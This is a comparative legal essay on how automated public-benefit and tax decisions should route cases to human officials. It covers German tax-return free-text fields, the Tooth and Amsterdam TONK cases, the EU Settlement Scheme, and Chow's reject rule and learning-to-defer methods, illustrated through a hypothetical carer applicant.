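Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, accepted in 2019 that authorities may use algorithms even for discretionary decisions. The case concerned software that allocated teachers to schools. The court's conditions included transparency and a chance for the people affected to participate. Under a 2025 law, AI may only support the decision, and an official must remain responsible for it. Ferrari Zumbini calls this "dual" discretion because the authority makes part of the choice when it sets the weights and thresholds, and the official makes the rest when reviewing each result.

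Ferrari Zumbini proposes classifying decisions as human, automated or hybrid, in addition to the older distinction between discretionary and non-discretionary decisions. A speed-camera fine can be fully automated and involves no discretion. A benefit that an official awards after software has scored the applicant is hybrid and may well involve discretion. Under this classification, fully automated decisions would need rigorous testing beforehand and an easy way to challenge them afterwards. The reasons for a hybrid decision would have to cover both the calculation and whatever the official added.

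Ms K's council exercised its discretion about carers in advance only if officials considered unpaid care when they chose the eight fields. If they discussed it and decided to leave it out, the council has a policy on carers, and Ms K can ask for an exception. If nobody thought of carers, the council cannot truthfully tell her that it exercised discretion about them at the design stage. The minutes of a few meetings might show which happened.

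Ms K could not tell from the label "hybrid", any more than from "in the loop", whether an official had really thought about her application. Ferrari Zumbini suggests that an official who departs from the algorithm's result should explain why, while one who agrees may cite the algorithm's criteria, which makes agreeing less work. Citing the criteria would also be a poor way to refuse Ms K, because they do not include unpaid care and so the reasons would not answer her argument.

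### What a referral leaves to the software

Suppose the council lets its software decide every application unless the applicant flags an issue the software cannot handle. Whether this would comply with a ban like section 35a depends partly on how much of the case the official receives.

Suppose the software scores need out of 100 and the council pays anyone who scores at least 60. Ms K scores 52. The software refers only the question about her sister to an official, who may add up to five points for unpaid care. Ms K can reach 57 at most, so the software refuses her whatever the official thinks, and no official considers whether to pay her. A German court would have good reason to reject a claim that this decision was not entirely automatic because a human supplied one of the numbers, since the human had no say in the choice that the law gives to the council. The claim would be much stronger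 if the official received the whole application and could pay Ms K despite her score.

Ms K's neighbour, Mr L, also scores 52, but he flags nothing and the software refuses him. As section 35a is worded, his refusal looks unlawful however carefully an official deals with Ms K's case. Referring other people's cases to an official only makes it less obvious that people like him are refused automatically by default. The council might argue that it used up its discretion when it adopted a policy for ordinary cases, leaving only unusual cases to decide. But someone has to judge whether a case is ordinary, and here the software treats Mr L's as ordinary because he wrote nothing.

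The same refusal would be more likely to survive a challenge in England. A flag that reaches an official with real power to depart from the score comes close to the willingness to listen that Lord Reid required. If the form explained the flag clearly, Mr L had the same opportunity as Ms K. This answers the complaint about fettering but not the one about delegation, because the software still decided his application. The council would have to show that it had the power to let the software do so. A court might also ask, as in Päraküla, whether the council's own files contained something relevant about Mr L that the software had ignored.

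The council could try to avoid both the German ban and the delegation problem by having an official sign every decision. If she signs 300 in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each. A human would then formally have decided Mr L's case, but she would hardly have had time to do more than read his score.

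## How an addressee flags an issue

An official who has 96 seconds for each application would do better to spend less time on most of them and more on a few. A flag lets applicants point out which ones need more time. How well this works depends on when the authority offers the flag, what it invites people to write, and what it must do with their answers. A statute settles much of this for German income tax.

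### A field that stops the software

In 2016 Germany amended its Fiscal Code, which governs tax procedure, to let tax offices assess returns without an official looking at them. Section 155(4), as reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, allows full automation *soweit* ("to the extent that") there is no reason for an official to handle the case. Section 150(7) requires the tax authorities to provide a space in the return for information that the taxpayer thinks calls for an official. Under section 155(4), an entry in that space always counts as a reason for an official to handle the case.

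An official therefore has to deal with a taxpayer's point even if the tax office thinks it is hopeless. Kube (2021), in *Steuer 4.0*, a lecture on digital tax administration, concludes that taxpayers can use the field to force an official to act. He thinks this probably also keeps the procedure within European data protection law, which restricts solely automated decisions (those with no meaningful human involvement).

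Germany's Federal Chamber of Tax Advisers (Bundessteuerberaterkammer) asked for such a field during the debate on the reform. Its guidance note, *Freitextfeld in Steuererklärungen*, explains that taxpayers can use the field to ask for a closer look at a legal question or to declare that they have departed from the tax authorities' view of the law. The field first appeared on the income tax return for 2017, and advance returns for value added tax also have one.

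The field consists of a code number, which signals to the software that the taxpayer has made an entry, and a text, which explains the point to the official. The software doesn't need to process the text. A system with fixed inputs can therefore handle an argument it has no specific input for, because it only needs to register that there is one.

### One return, from entry to assessment

Suppose an employee, Ms B, has paid €2,000 for a language course that she considers work training, but the tax authorities' published guidance treats such courses as a private expense.

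Ms B's employer has already reported her wages before she opens the form. The tax administration (Finanzverwaltung) explains in its instructions for the 2025 return that it holds such data on wages, pensions and some insurance contributions, and that taxpayers generally need not enter them again. A letter about the forms from the finance ministry (BMF) adds that these data count as the taxpayer's own statements. If the reported wages are wrong, Ms B has to enter the figure she thinks is right. The form has a line for that, so she doesn't need the free-text field. Ms K could correct her £6,000 of savings in the same way.

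The course is a different kind of problem, because nobody disputes that it cost €2,000. Ms B enters the cost with her other work expenses. In the free-text field, she writes that she knows the authorities' view and explains why she thinks her course is an exception. The software is then not allowed to decide on the deduction by itself. An official has to read her explanation and decide whether the law allows the deduction, and then the software can calculate the tax.

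If Ms B had left the field empty, the software would have checked her return for signs of risk and, if it found none, issued the assessment without anyone reading the return. Section 155(4) treats the authority as having decided when the computer finishes. In German tax law, then, there can be a decision even if no person has reached a conclusion, a question that divided the Australian judges in *Pintarich*.

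Ms B then receives her assessment. Kube notes that the authorities don't have to say on it that it was fully automated, so she may be unable to tell whether anyone read her explanation. Section 155(4) entitles her to an official's attention but not to a reply. It also contains no rule for when the software goes ahead despite her entry. Her remedy in either situation is to object to the assessment, and Kube points out that a plain email without a signature is enough.

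The word *soweit* also limits the official's duty to what the entry covers, so a note about a language course does not oblige anyone to look at Ms B's pension contributions. The Bundessteuerberaterkammer describes the effect more broadly, as a personal check of the return. An official who has the return open may well look at the rest, but the statute does not require it.

Splitting a tax return this way usually does little harm, because whether the course is deductible does not depend on Ms B's pension. Ms K's care for her sister, however, has to be weighed together with her income, rent and debts, so a council that copied the German rule would have to drop the *soweit* and send her whole application to the official.

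A larger difference between the two cases is that tax assessment is mostly not discretionary. The official who reads Ms B's note must decide whether the law allows the deduction and cannot grant it out of sympathy. Kube points out that section 155(4), unlike section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, does not exclude discretionary decisions, but that such decisions are rare in tax law and the federal government expected that officials would generally handle them. The German field therefore shows how a flag can take a case out of an automated process, but not how well officials use a flag when they have discretion.

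### What belongs in the field

According to the form, taxpayers should use the field if they want to report facts that go beyond or differ from their other entries. That could cover almost anything, and tax advisers have had to work out when their clients should use the field. In the title of *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld?*, Zumwinkel, Lattmann and Freys (2025) ask whether it is a tax trap.

Zumwinkel and colleagues conclude that a taxpayer never has to use the field itself, but has to supply the information when she can see that the software would otherwise produce a wrong assessment, for example because she has relied on a legal view that the authorities reject. If she leaves it out, her return may be incomplete, with possible consequences under tax law or even criminal law. She may give the information in a cover letter instead of the field, but they still recommend using the field, or at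 least mentioning the letter there, especially where the law requires electronic filing.

The statute supports this advice. Section 155(4) gives an entry in the field only as an example of a reason for an official to step in, so a letter could be another. But the software can detect an entry in the field, whereas a separate letter may reach an official after the software has finished.

Taxpayers can also flag too much. Zumwinkel and colleagues see no need to use the field to repeat what the tax office provably already knows from a full disclosure. The Bundessteuerberaterkammer advises its members against ticking the box on every return, because this would defeat the purpose of automation and provoke a reaction from the authorities. Its rule of thumb is to use the field whenever an adviser would once have sent a cover letter, and to include the explanation the letter would have contained.

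That rule suits professionals who know the authorities' views and can tell when a client's case departs from them. Ms K has probably never seen the council's rules on hardship payments. If the council told her to write something only when the standard process would get her case wrong, she would have to guess how the standard process works.

Ms K and Ms B also have opposite reasons to use a flag. Ms B may lose by flagging the €2,000, since the software might otherwise have let it through. For her, the field is partly a way to avoid being accused of hiding something. Ms K hopes to gain from her flag, and nobody will prosecute her for failing to mention her sister. A warning about incomplete information makes sense on a tax return, but on a hardship form it might deter the people the council wants to hear from.

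### A duty to consider, without a field

Most German authorities outside tax and social security follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which handles the problem differently. Under section 24(1), an authority that uses automatic equipment to issue decisions must take account of facts a party has stated if they are significant for the individual case and the automated procedure would not have established them. Ms K's care for her sister closely fits this description.

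Section 24(1) does not require the authority to provide a field. It also leaves the authority to judge whether a stated fact is significant, whereas the Fiscal Code leaves that judgment to the taxpayer. No one can know whether a statement is significant until someone reads it, which a fixed-input system cannot do. An authority that takes section 24(1) seriously therefore needs either staff to read all the free text it receives or a signal like the one on the tax return.

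The duty also covers only facts. If Ms K wrote that the council had misread the word "household", she would be making a legal argument, and section 24(1) would not oblige the council to deal with it before deciding. The council must still apply its rules correctly. By contrast, one of the main purposes of the free-text field on a tax return is to flag disagreements about the law.

Under section 28 of the same Act, an authority must give a person a hearing, meaning a chance to comment on the relevant facts, before it makes a decision that encroaches on that person's rights. Section 28(2) no. 4 allows the authority to skip the hearing for decisions it issues with automatic equipment, if the circumstances do not call for one. Read with section 24(1), this means the authority may not have to ask for a person's comments but must consider any significant facts the person volunteers.

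An applicant may have no right to a hearing. In *Case 1* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), a collection of lawyers' answers from several countries to one invented case, the German contributors explain that the courts do not treat the refusal of an application as an encroachment. The courts reason that the applicant does not yet have the right she is asking for. Most German legal writers disagree, because missing out on a benefit is also a disadvantage. On the courts' view, section 28 would give Ms K no hearing whether an official or a machine refused her. A free-text field with the same effect as the one on the tax return would help her more than the general right to be heard.

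### Mr Tooth's white space

British tax returns also have room for free text, but in *HMRC v Tooth* that text had no effect on the software. Mr Tooth had taken part in a tax avoidance scheme and wanted to set the resulting loss against his income.

According to the summary of the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs (Appellant) v Tooth (Respondent)* (2021), Mr Tooth filed his return in January 2009 with commercial software that the revenue authority had approved. A fault in the software made it impossible to enter his loss in the right box. He entered it in another box on the advice of the software company's engineers, who also told him to explain this in one of the return's white spaces.

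Mr Tooth's tax agents entered the loss in the boxes for partnership income. According to Rudge Revenue Review (2021), they had to make up a partnership, with a tax reference number, before the software would accept the entry. In the white space they wrote, "I sustained an employment related loss for which relief is being claimed now", and referred the reader to the partnership pages. The form then added up the boxes and showed that Mr Tooth was due a repayment.

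The revenue authority had thought from the start that the scheme did not work, but it failed to open an appropriate enquiry. In 2014 it tried to recover the tax under a power that applied only if Mr Tooth had caused the shortfall deliberately. The computer had processed the partnership entry alone, but the court refused to read it that way, partly because the authority had invited taxpayers to add information in the white spaces. The court added that, even if the return had been inaccurate, Mr Tooth had not meant to mislead anyone and had done his best with "an intractable online form". Sales, who wrote the judgment with Lord Briggs, later described the white space as a way to free taxpayers from the limits of the boxes.

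*Tooth* would help Ms K if the council refused her and then claimed that she had never mentioned her sister, because her text would be part of the application even if only a computer had processed it. But the case was about whether a taxpayer had misled the authority. The court did not have to decide whether anyone should have read the white space before the software processed the return. Mr Tooth's explanation had no effect on the calculation in 2009, although it protected him twelve years later.

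The British form had a box for text but no way to signal that the text needed attention. If Ms K's council provides only a box of that kind, the software could refuse her without anyone reading her paragraph about her sister. She could then argue that the council had ignored a relevant matter, and rely on *Tooth* to show that the matter was before it. But she would have to go to court to get this attention, while a German taxpayer gets it by filling in a field.

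### The form that closed early

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Dutch municipalities ran a scheme called TONK for households whose income had fallen so far that they could no longer pay essential costs. *Rechtbank Amsterdam 17 mei 2022, AB 2023/12* (Barkhuysen and van Boven, 2023) reprints and discusses a judgment about an Amsterdam resident who applied online on 1 August 2021. After entering some of his details, he saw a message saying that he was not entitled to the payment because his housing costs were too low, and that he could not fill in the rest of the form.

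He took a screenshot of the message and lodged an objection eight days later. The city replied that there was nothing to object to, because its system only kept people who did not qualify from completing the form, and such people received no decision. In May 2022, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that the message was a decision he could challenge, because it refused him a payment and included the reason. The court did not consider the format an obstacle, since an email can also be a decision.

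The applicant thought that his mortgage repayments should count as housing costs. The city's policy counted only a homeowner's mortgage interest and ground rent, plus a flat €100 for other expenses. He could not have made this argument on the online form. After he objected, the city let him apply on paper in October, and refused him again. The court upheld the second refusal. His interest, ground rent and repayments came to about €301 a month, which was below the €330 limit even by his reading of the rules.

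An official could have told him this in August. The answer would still have been no, but he would have known that the city had considered his point and why it made no difference. Barkhuysen and van Boven ask why such forms do not let people object online, or at least explain how to object on paper, as some municipalities' forms do. In their view, a city that leaves this out invites suspicion that it wants to avoid objections.

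The case also shows that a flag can be in the wrong place. Many forms invite further comments on the last page, but this applicant never reached it. He needed the flag next to the question about housing costs or on the screen that turned him away.

Lawyers from several countries then analysed a hypothetical modelled on the case. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, traces the hypothetical to a Dutch participant's example at a 2024 meeting in Rome. A restaurant owner called Mrs Ratatouille applies for a €5,000 bonus to make up for pandemic losses. She fills in every field, and the platform notifies her that she is not eligible. It gives no reason and does not let her correct the application or submit another. When she asks the responsible office, it tells her that the block amounts to a formal refusal.

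Mrs Ratatouille is worse off than the man in Amsterdam, who knew that the problem was his housing costs. She may have mistyped a figure, but she cannot find out. Letting her flag an issue would help only if the platform also told her which requirement she had failed, because otherwise she would not know what to write.

Most contributors agree that the applicant in *Case 1* could challenge the refusal, though for different reasons. The Estonian contributor finds the case rather unlikely in Estonia, where online services must let people resume an interrupted application or start again. The contributor on European Union law sees a clear breach of the right to be heard and the duty to give reasons. The German contributors expect a court to object to the missing reasons, although the authority could still supply them during the proceedings.

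The German contributors also think Mrs Ratatouille had not yet appealed when she contacted the office, because she had only asked for an explanation, and an appeal has to show that the person wants to contest the decision. Ms K could have the same problem. If she used her flag to write "Why don't you ask about carers?", the council might treat this as a general enquiry and let the software carry on. The council can avoid this by promising on the form that an official will read anything an applicant writes there before the council decides.

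### How to ask Ms K

The council still has to choose what to ask. The simplest option is an open text box with a question such as "Is there anything else we should know?" Ms K can put anything in it, including circumstances the council hasn't anticipated. But she has to realise that her sister is relevant to an application about her own finances. She may write only that things are hard at the moment, and the official would learn very little from that.

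A list of grounds helps her more. If one of the options is "I care for another adult", she will recognise her situation, and the software can pass her case to someone who knows about carers. But whoever writes the list must already have thought of carers, and could have added a ninth field almost as easily. If the list includes only illness, bereavement and caring for a child, Ms K may conclude that caring for her sister does not count. The council can add "other", but by the time she reaches it she has read a list that seems to show what the council considers important.

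The third option is a guided question about one part of the applicant's life, with follow-up questions based on the answer. The council could ask whether anything limits the hours she can work. If Ms K answers yes, the council asks what it is, how many hours a week it takes and what it costs her. She would then mention the bus fares, which she might have left out of an open box. Whoever writes the question doesn't need to have carers in mind, because it covers anything that limits working hours.

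The wording that would work best depends on which of her five arguments Ms K wants to make.

| Ms K's argument | Open box | Option on a list | Guided question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her savings are £600, not £6,000 | Works if she has seen the wrong figure | "One of your figures is wrong" | "We have your savings as £6,000. Is this correct?" |
| She cares for her sister | Works if she thinks of mentioning it | "I care for another adult" | "Does anything limit the hours you can work?" |
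| Her rent should count for more | Works if she knows that rent is only one factor | "I have a cost that I cannot reduce" | "Which of your costs could you not cut?" |
| The council has misread "household" | Works if she knows the rule | "I disagree with how you apply the rules" | "Does anyone outside your home depend on you?" |
| She should be an exception | Works if she knows that exceptions are possible | "My situation is unusual" | Hard to write for circumstances that nobody has foreseen |

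Ms K could make all five arguments in the open box, but each would require her to know something. Guided questions require her to know much less. She could tell the council that her sister depends on her without knowing about the dispute over the word "household", and an official could then spot the legal point. Guided questions work least well for the last argument, because the council cannot foresee what to ask. A sensible form would therefore start with a few guided questions, followed by an open box.

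Evidence on how well such designs work is scarce. The Algorithm Register's *Application form Bbz*, an entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, describes a form built around guided questions. Amsterdam has used it since April 2022, a month before the court ruled on the screenshot, for self-employed people who need income support. Applicants answer questions about their past profits, recent turnover and whether they also want a business loan, among other things. The software compares some of the answers with official records. If everything fits, it grants the benefit, which happens in about 5% of cases. It sends all other applications to an employee with a list of points to look into.

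Applicants using this form do not need to know that an answer will send their case to a human, and the software never refuses anyone. Because of this caution, staff still handle about 95% of the applications, according to the register. Before introducing the form, the city ran a user study to find out whether people understood it and which questions needed explaining. The register does not show whether applicants with unusual circumstances succeed in explaining them.

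Ms K's council could let its software decide more cases than that, but a broad question will still give officials a lot to read. Suppose 1,000 people apply in a month and 400 answer that something limits the hours they can work. Kube reports that German officials often have less than 20 minutes to check an employee's tax return. At 20 minutes each, the council's officials would need about 133 hours a month to check the 400 applications. A narrower question, about caring for another adult, might produce 60 applications to check, which would take 20 hours. It would cover Ms K but miss an applicant whose hours are limited by something the council has not thought of.

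## How a system decides which cases go to a human

A question on the form can send Ms K's application to an official, depending on her answer. The council can also set its own triggers, which work even for applicants who write nothing, but these can use only information the council already holds.

### Triggers that need no flag

The council could list conditions that always send a case to an official, such as an applicant under 18 or a household of more than eight people. Estonia's Environmental Board does this with forests under conservation restrictions. Such a list is easy to explain and check, but it only catches conditions that somebody has thought of and that a field in the software shows. It would miss unpaid care, which nobody thought of and no field shows.

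A system can also refer a case when data do not match. If Ms K enters savings of £600 and the council's records show £6,000, the software cannot determine which figure is correct, but it can detect the difference and refer the case. A mismatch may only mean that the records are poor, for instance because someone who has married appears under two surnames. Comparing records also cannot reveal a fact that is missing from both sets.

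The council could also refer every case that the software would otherwise refuse. Officials would then read Ms K's case and also Mr L's, even though he flagged nothing. This would take a lot of staff time. If 1,000 people apply in a month and the software would refuse half of them, officials would have 500 cases to read, which at 20 minutes each is about 167 hours of work.

Referring only the cases in which the software's decision is uncertain would take less time, but the software must then estimate how likely each decision is to be right. A points table cannot do this, because a score such as Ms K's 52 out of 100 is not a probability. The council could refer everyone who scores between 55 and 65, but it would be guessing where to set the limits, and Ms K would not be referred.

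A learned model can give a probability, such as a 93% chance that refusal is right. "Right" usually means matching what officials decided in similar past cases. If those officials never asked about unpaid care, the model may assign a very high probability to a decision that nobody has properly considered.

### Chow's rule

The usual answer to how unsure the software should be before it refers a case is Chow's rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 and a referral costs c. If the software's most likely outcome has probability p, then letting the software decide costs 1 − p on average, because that is how often it will be wrong. Referring the case costs c. The council should therefore refer the case when

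1 − max P(y|x) > c,

where x is the recorded data, y is a possible outcome, and "max" picks the probability of the likeliest one. The total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual cases, so choosing the cheaper option in each case gives the lowest total. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, gives the general version, in which errors can have any cost and the software refers a case once the expected cost of deciding it reaches c.

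Suppose c is 0.1, meaning the council would accept ten referrals to avoid one error. If the software is 85% confident, its chance of error is 0.15, so it refers the case. If it is 93% confident, its chance of error is 0.07, so it decides the case itself. The confidence estimate only has to fall on the correct side of 90%. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, when c is 0.2 it doesn't matter whether the true figure is above 0.88 or above 0.96. An overconfident model is more of a problem, because it will decide cases it should refer.

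The example so far treats a wrong refusal and a wrong payment as equally bad. A council running a hardship fund might consider a wrong refusal five times as bad. If q is the probability that the applicant should be paid, the expected loss is then 5q from refusing her and 1 − q from paying her. With c still at 0.1, the software may pay her if q is at least 0.9, but may refuse her only if q is at most 0.02, instead of 0.1 as before. The worse the council considers a wrong refusal to be, the fewer applicants the software can refuse, until almost every possible refusal goes to an official.

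Low confidence in this sense covers only some of the cases that might need a person. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the data fit more than one outcome, from novel cases, where the model has had few or no similar examples to learn from. A model can be confident about a novel case without good reason, so the council would need a separate check for unfamiliar data. Neither check would pick out Ms K, because her eight answers are ordinary.

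### Comparing the software with the reviewer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every referral, however good the reviewer is. Systems built with learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, also estimate how often the reviewer would be right. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state that the best possible rule is to refer a case if the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the software.

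Comparing the software's confidence with officials' accuracy can reverse the results of Chow's rule. If the software is 85% confident in a case of a type that officials get right 80% of the time, it should keep the case. If it is 93% confident but officials get that type of case right 97% of the time, it should refer the case.

Reviewers' accuracy also varies over the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The method in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* therefore learns how a reviewer's accuracy changes over a session. In a photograph-sorting task, the software and reviewer together were 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate with this method than with one that ignored time. The reviewers were simulations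 that followed the accuracy of three real people. When Mou and colleagues replayed those people's actual answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) presents a method for choosing between several reviewers. The method picked reviewers who were right considerably more often than those picked by a simple rule, which sends any photograph below 50% confidence to a randomly chosen reviewer. A council could use a similar method to send carers' cases to an official who knows about care, if its data showed who the carers were.

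A hardship fund would struggle to train any of these systems. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists what its analysis assumes, including past cases with known correct answers and a record of what each reviewer said. There is a correct answer to what a photograph of a frog shows, but two conscientious officials might lawfully disagree about whether to pay Ms K. If the council treated a senior official's opinion as the correct answer, the system would learn to refer cases to whoever agreed with that official. It would also learn about its reviewers only from the cases it sent them. Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely refers cases cannot detect when a tired reviewer has recovered.

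### Reviews that could change the result

A reviewer may know more than the software and still not change the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that an authority with little time for reviews should review the cases where the reviewer's answer could change the decision. They tested this on 500 chest X-rays with an image model and five radiologists. For each radiologist, they treated the majority view of the other four as the truth.

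They then compared ways of choosing 10% of the images for review, with both types of error equally costly.

| How the system chose images for review | Gain in correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Expected benefit of a changed decision | 8.8 points |
| Closeness to the decision threshold | 7.4 points |
| At random | 3.9 points |
| Learning to defer (one simple version) | 2.9 points |

One version of learning to defer did worse than chance, although another did considerably better. Simply choosing cases close to the threshold did well. When Shah and colleagues weighted false alarms five times as heavily as missed findings, review lost most of its value. Among the tenth of cases in which the radiologist and the model disagreed most, the radiologist's opinion was not enough to change the decision in 97%.

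By this measure, a review that can add at most five points to Ms K's score is worthless, which is a good reason to remove the cap. But if the council used the same measure to decide who deserves a hearing, it would turn away the people who seemed least likely to win, contrary to Lord Reed's guidance in *Osborn*. The method of Shah and colleagues is suited to making decisions more accurate, but it gives no weight to an applicant's interest in having someone consider what she says.

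It also predicts the reviewer's answer from the recorded data. If an official would change her mind only after hearing about the sister, the software cannot predict that.

### Applicants whom the data cannot tell apart

This limit can be serious. Suppose 10,000 applicants have identical recorded data, but 3% of them are in a relevant situation that the form does not record, such as caring for a sister. Refusal is right for only 10% of this group, but for 99% of the others.

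| | With the unrecorded fact | Without it | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |
| Refusal is right | 30 | 9,603 | 9,633 |
| Refusal is wrong | 270 | 97 | 367 |

The software has the same data on everyone, so it must give everyone the same confidence:

0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.963.

The chance of error is 0.037, which is below the threshold c of 0.1, so Chow's rule refers nobody to a human. The software then wrongly refuses 270 people in Ms K's position.

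The model's estimate is correct. Refusal is right for 96.3% of these applicants, and more past cases with the same eight fields would only confirm the figure. The council cannot refer only the 300 by changing the settings. If it lowered c below 0.037, or counted a wrong refusal as five times as bad (raising the expected loss from refusing to about 0.18), the system would refer all 10,000 applicants. Learning to defer has the same problem. It refers everyone if officials who phoned each applicant would be right 98% of the time, and no one if they would be right 95% of the time.

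A flag can separate them because it adds information that the eight fields don't contain. If all of the 300 used it and nobody else did, officials would read for 100 hours instead of more than 3,300, and could find almost three-quarters of the wrong refusals. In practice, some carers would stay silent and some people with nothing relevant to add would write anyway.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, make a similar argument about medicine. If a doctor can tell which of two patients with identical chest X-rays has a collapsed lung, the doctor must know something the X-rays don't show. Identical X-rays are rare, so the researchers look for groups of patients who are "indistinguishable" to a chosen class of models. In such a group, the covariance between any of these models' predictions and the true outcome (a measure of how closely the two move together)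 is at most a small number α. For the council's 10,000 applicants, the covariance is exactly zero because every model gives them all the same prediction.

Alur and colleagues then check whether doctors' predictions are still related to the outcome within a group. The algorithms in their study did better than the doctors on average, but in one X-ray task the doctors' opinions could improve the predictions for groups that made up nearly 30% of patients. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) concludes that if people have information missing from the training data, there is reason to think that no learning algorithm, however sophisticated, can replace them.

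A doctor may have this information because she has examined the patient. An official who opens Ms K's file and finds the same eight answers has no more information than the software had. A referral helps only if the official also receives what Ms K wrote, or asks her.

The council could also phone a random sample of the applicants it is about to refuse. Among 200 people chosen from the 10,000, the unrecorded fact would apply to about six. The calls would help very few applicants directly, but they might show the council that its form should ask about care.

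### Residence checks for EU citizens

The UK's EU Settlement Scheme combines several of these triggers. It lets EU citizens who lived in the country before Brexit stay there. People with settled status may stay permanently, while pre-settled status lasts five years and the government can extend it. *Justice in Automated Administration* (Tomlinson, 2020) describes the original process, in which settled status generally required five years of continuous residence.

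An applicant enters her name, date of birth and National Insurance number. The software sends these to the tax and welfare departments and applies rules to the records they return. Five years of residence is a pass, a shorter period is a partial pass, and no matching record is a fail. The rules are fairly generous. According to *How the automated check calculates the period of residence*, one weekly payslip counts as a month of residence, and an annual tax return with self-employment income counts as a whole tax year.

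The Home Office's *EU Settlement Scheme* guidance promises that nobody will be refused solely because of this check. An applicant who disagrees with the result can upload documents for a caseworker to consider, and the form immediately shows her which periods she still has to prove. This is much better than the unexplained message that Mrs Ratatouille received, but it depends on the applicant disagreeing. If she has lived in the UK for five years but accepts a result that shows only four, she may get pre-settled status when she was entitled to settled status.

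The Home Office will not explain why a check missed part of someone's residence, because it fears identity theft and abuse, but it does list possible reasons. An employer may have misspelt the applicant's name or never registered her for tax, or she may have been a dependant on her partner's benefit claim.

By choosing which records to check, the government also chose who would need to find documents. Tomlinson warned that the check left out tax credits and child benefit, which women are more likely to receive, so women might fail it more often. The Home Office did not publish enough data to test this. In a parliamentary answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Immigration*, the government replied that child benefit was not good enough evidence of continuous residence, and that pay records already covered most people claiming working tax credit. That is a reason not to rely on the records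 as proof of residence, but it does not justify leaving them out as a trigger for human review, since a child benefit claim could still have prompted a caseworker to look further. According to another answer in the same record, a caseworker may rerun a failed check if a match seems possible and would benefit the applicant.

The Home Office now also checks people who have not applied. Its *EU Settlement Scheme (EUSS) status automation update* (2026) reports that it had automatically moved 87,000 people from pre-settled to settled status by the end of 2025. Since April 2026 the software has looked for 30 months of tax or benefit records in the last 60 months. If it finds them, and no concern such as a criminal record arises, the person gets settled status. Otherwise their pre-settled status continues for another five years. Some groups, including children and family members from outside Europe,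 still have to apply.

The same process can lead to someone losing her status, and the Home Office uses caseworkers for this. A letter from the Home Office (2026) to the campaign group the3million describes the steps. Each morning, the software compares the previous day's unconfirmed cases with travel data and ranks them by time spent abroad. Caseworkers start with the longest absences and check them against passenger records. If the absence seems long enough, they write to tell the person that they are "minded to curtail" her status, and she has 28 days to respond. A caseworker must then decide whether removing her status would be proportionate, considering factors such as her health and why she was away. She can appeal against the decision.

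This trigger depends on how many caseworkers are free. If nobody reaches a case within six weeks, it leaves the list and the person keeps her pre-settled status. That is a reasonable default for someone who might have lost that status, but less so for someone with short absences who probably qualifies for settled status but lacks tax records. According to the Home Office, a caseworker may consider upgrading her if there is time. Otherwise she has to apply.

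### Automating only favourable outcomes

Ms K's council could let its software pay applicants but never refuse them, as Amsterdam does with income support for the self-employed. Ms K's and Mr L's cases would both go to an official. An applicant who receives everything she asked for has little reason to want a hearing, so the council could save time on her case without treating her unfairly.

The council would have to define a favourable outcome. If Ms K asks for £400 and the software awards her £100, she has received a payment but may still want to argue. Tomlinson makes this point about pre-settled status, which counts as a grant even though the holder may have wanted and qualified for settled status. The council could treat any award below the amount requested as adverse. That rule would not work for the Home Office's automatic conversions, because nobody has requested anything.

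An outcome may also favour the applicant at someone else's expense. The logging permits at Päraküla favoured the landowners, but their neighbours had objections. If the hardship fund has a fixed budget, every payment made by mistake leaves less for other applicants.

A quick approval can harm the applicant later if it was a mistake. In *IMA continues to raise concerns over EUSS status granted in error* (November 2026), the Independent Monitoring Authority criticised a Home Office policy of letting pre-settled status expire, instead of extending or upgrading it, when the department thinks it should never have been granted. The policy is not specific to automated decisions, but it illustrates the risk. If the council paid Ms K because of a wrong savings figure, it might ask for the money back after she had spent it.

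Canada's immigration department uses what it calls advanced analytics on temporary visa applications from people overseas. Such software could approve straightforward applications and leave the rest to an officer, so that a person made every refusal. It could also recommend refusals, or label some applicants as risky before an officer opened their files. The word "triage" could describe any of these uses, and an applicant with only a refusal letter could not find out which applied. In *Fair Process*, a law thesis on the department's systems, Tao (2025) argues that a failure to understand the process has made it hard for Canadian courts to review such decisions, and that Parliament should write procedural protections into the immigration statute.

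Even if the software can only approve, an officer who receives a file knows that the software did not approve it, as Ms K's reviewer would. If the file were marked "no rule for unpaid care", the reviewer would know to consider the sister, but if it were marked "not approved", she might think something was wrong with the application.

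## Hearing before the decision or review after it

The council could invite Ms K's comments before it decides. It could instead let the software decide and offer a review to anyone who asks, in which case a reviewer might not open her file until weeks after the software has refused her. It could also add a second automated round before a human takes over. An official can end up reading about her sister under any of these arrangements, but each requires different things of Ms K.

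### Before an adverse decision

Article 41(2) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person the right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. This lets them help shape the decision, rather than having to persuade officials to change it afterwards.

Because the right to be heard covers only adverse measures, authorities need not delay favourable decisions to collect comments. In *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, a comparison of eleven legal systems, De Bellis cites Article 41(2) to support the view that automated decisions most need procedural guarantees when they harm the person concerned. She reports that Chinese law forbids authorities to base unfavourable decisions solely on technology without human oversight.

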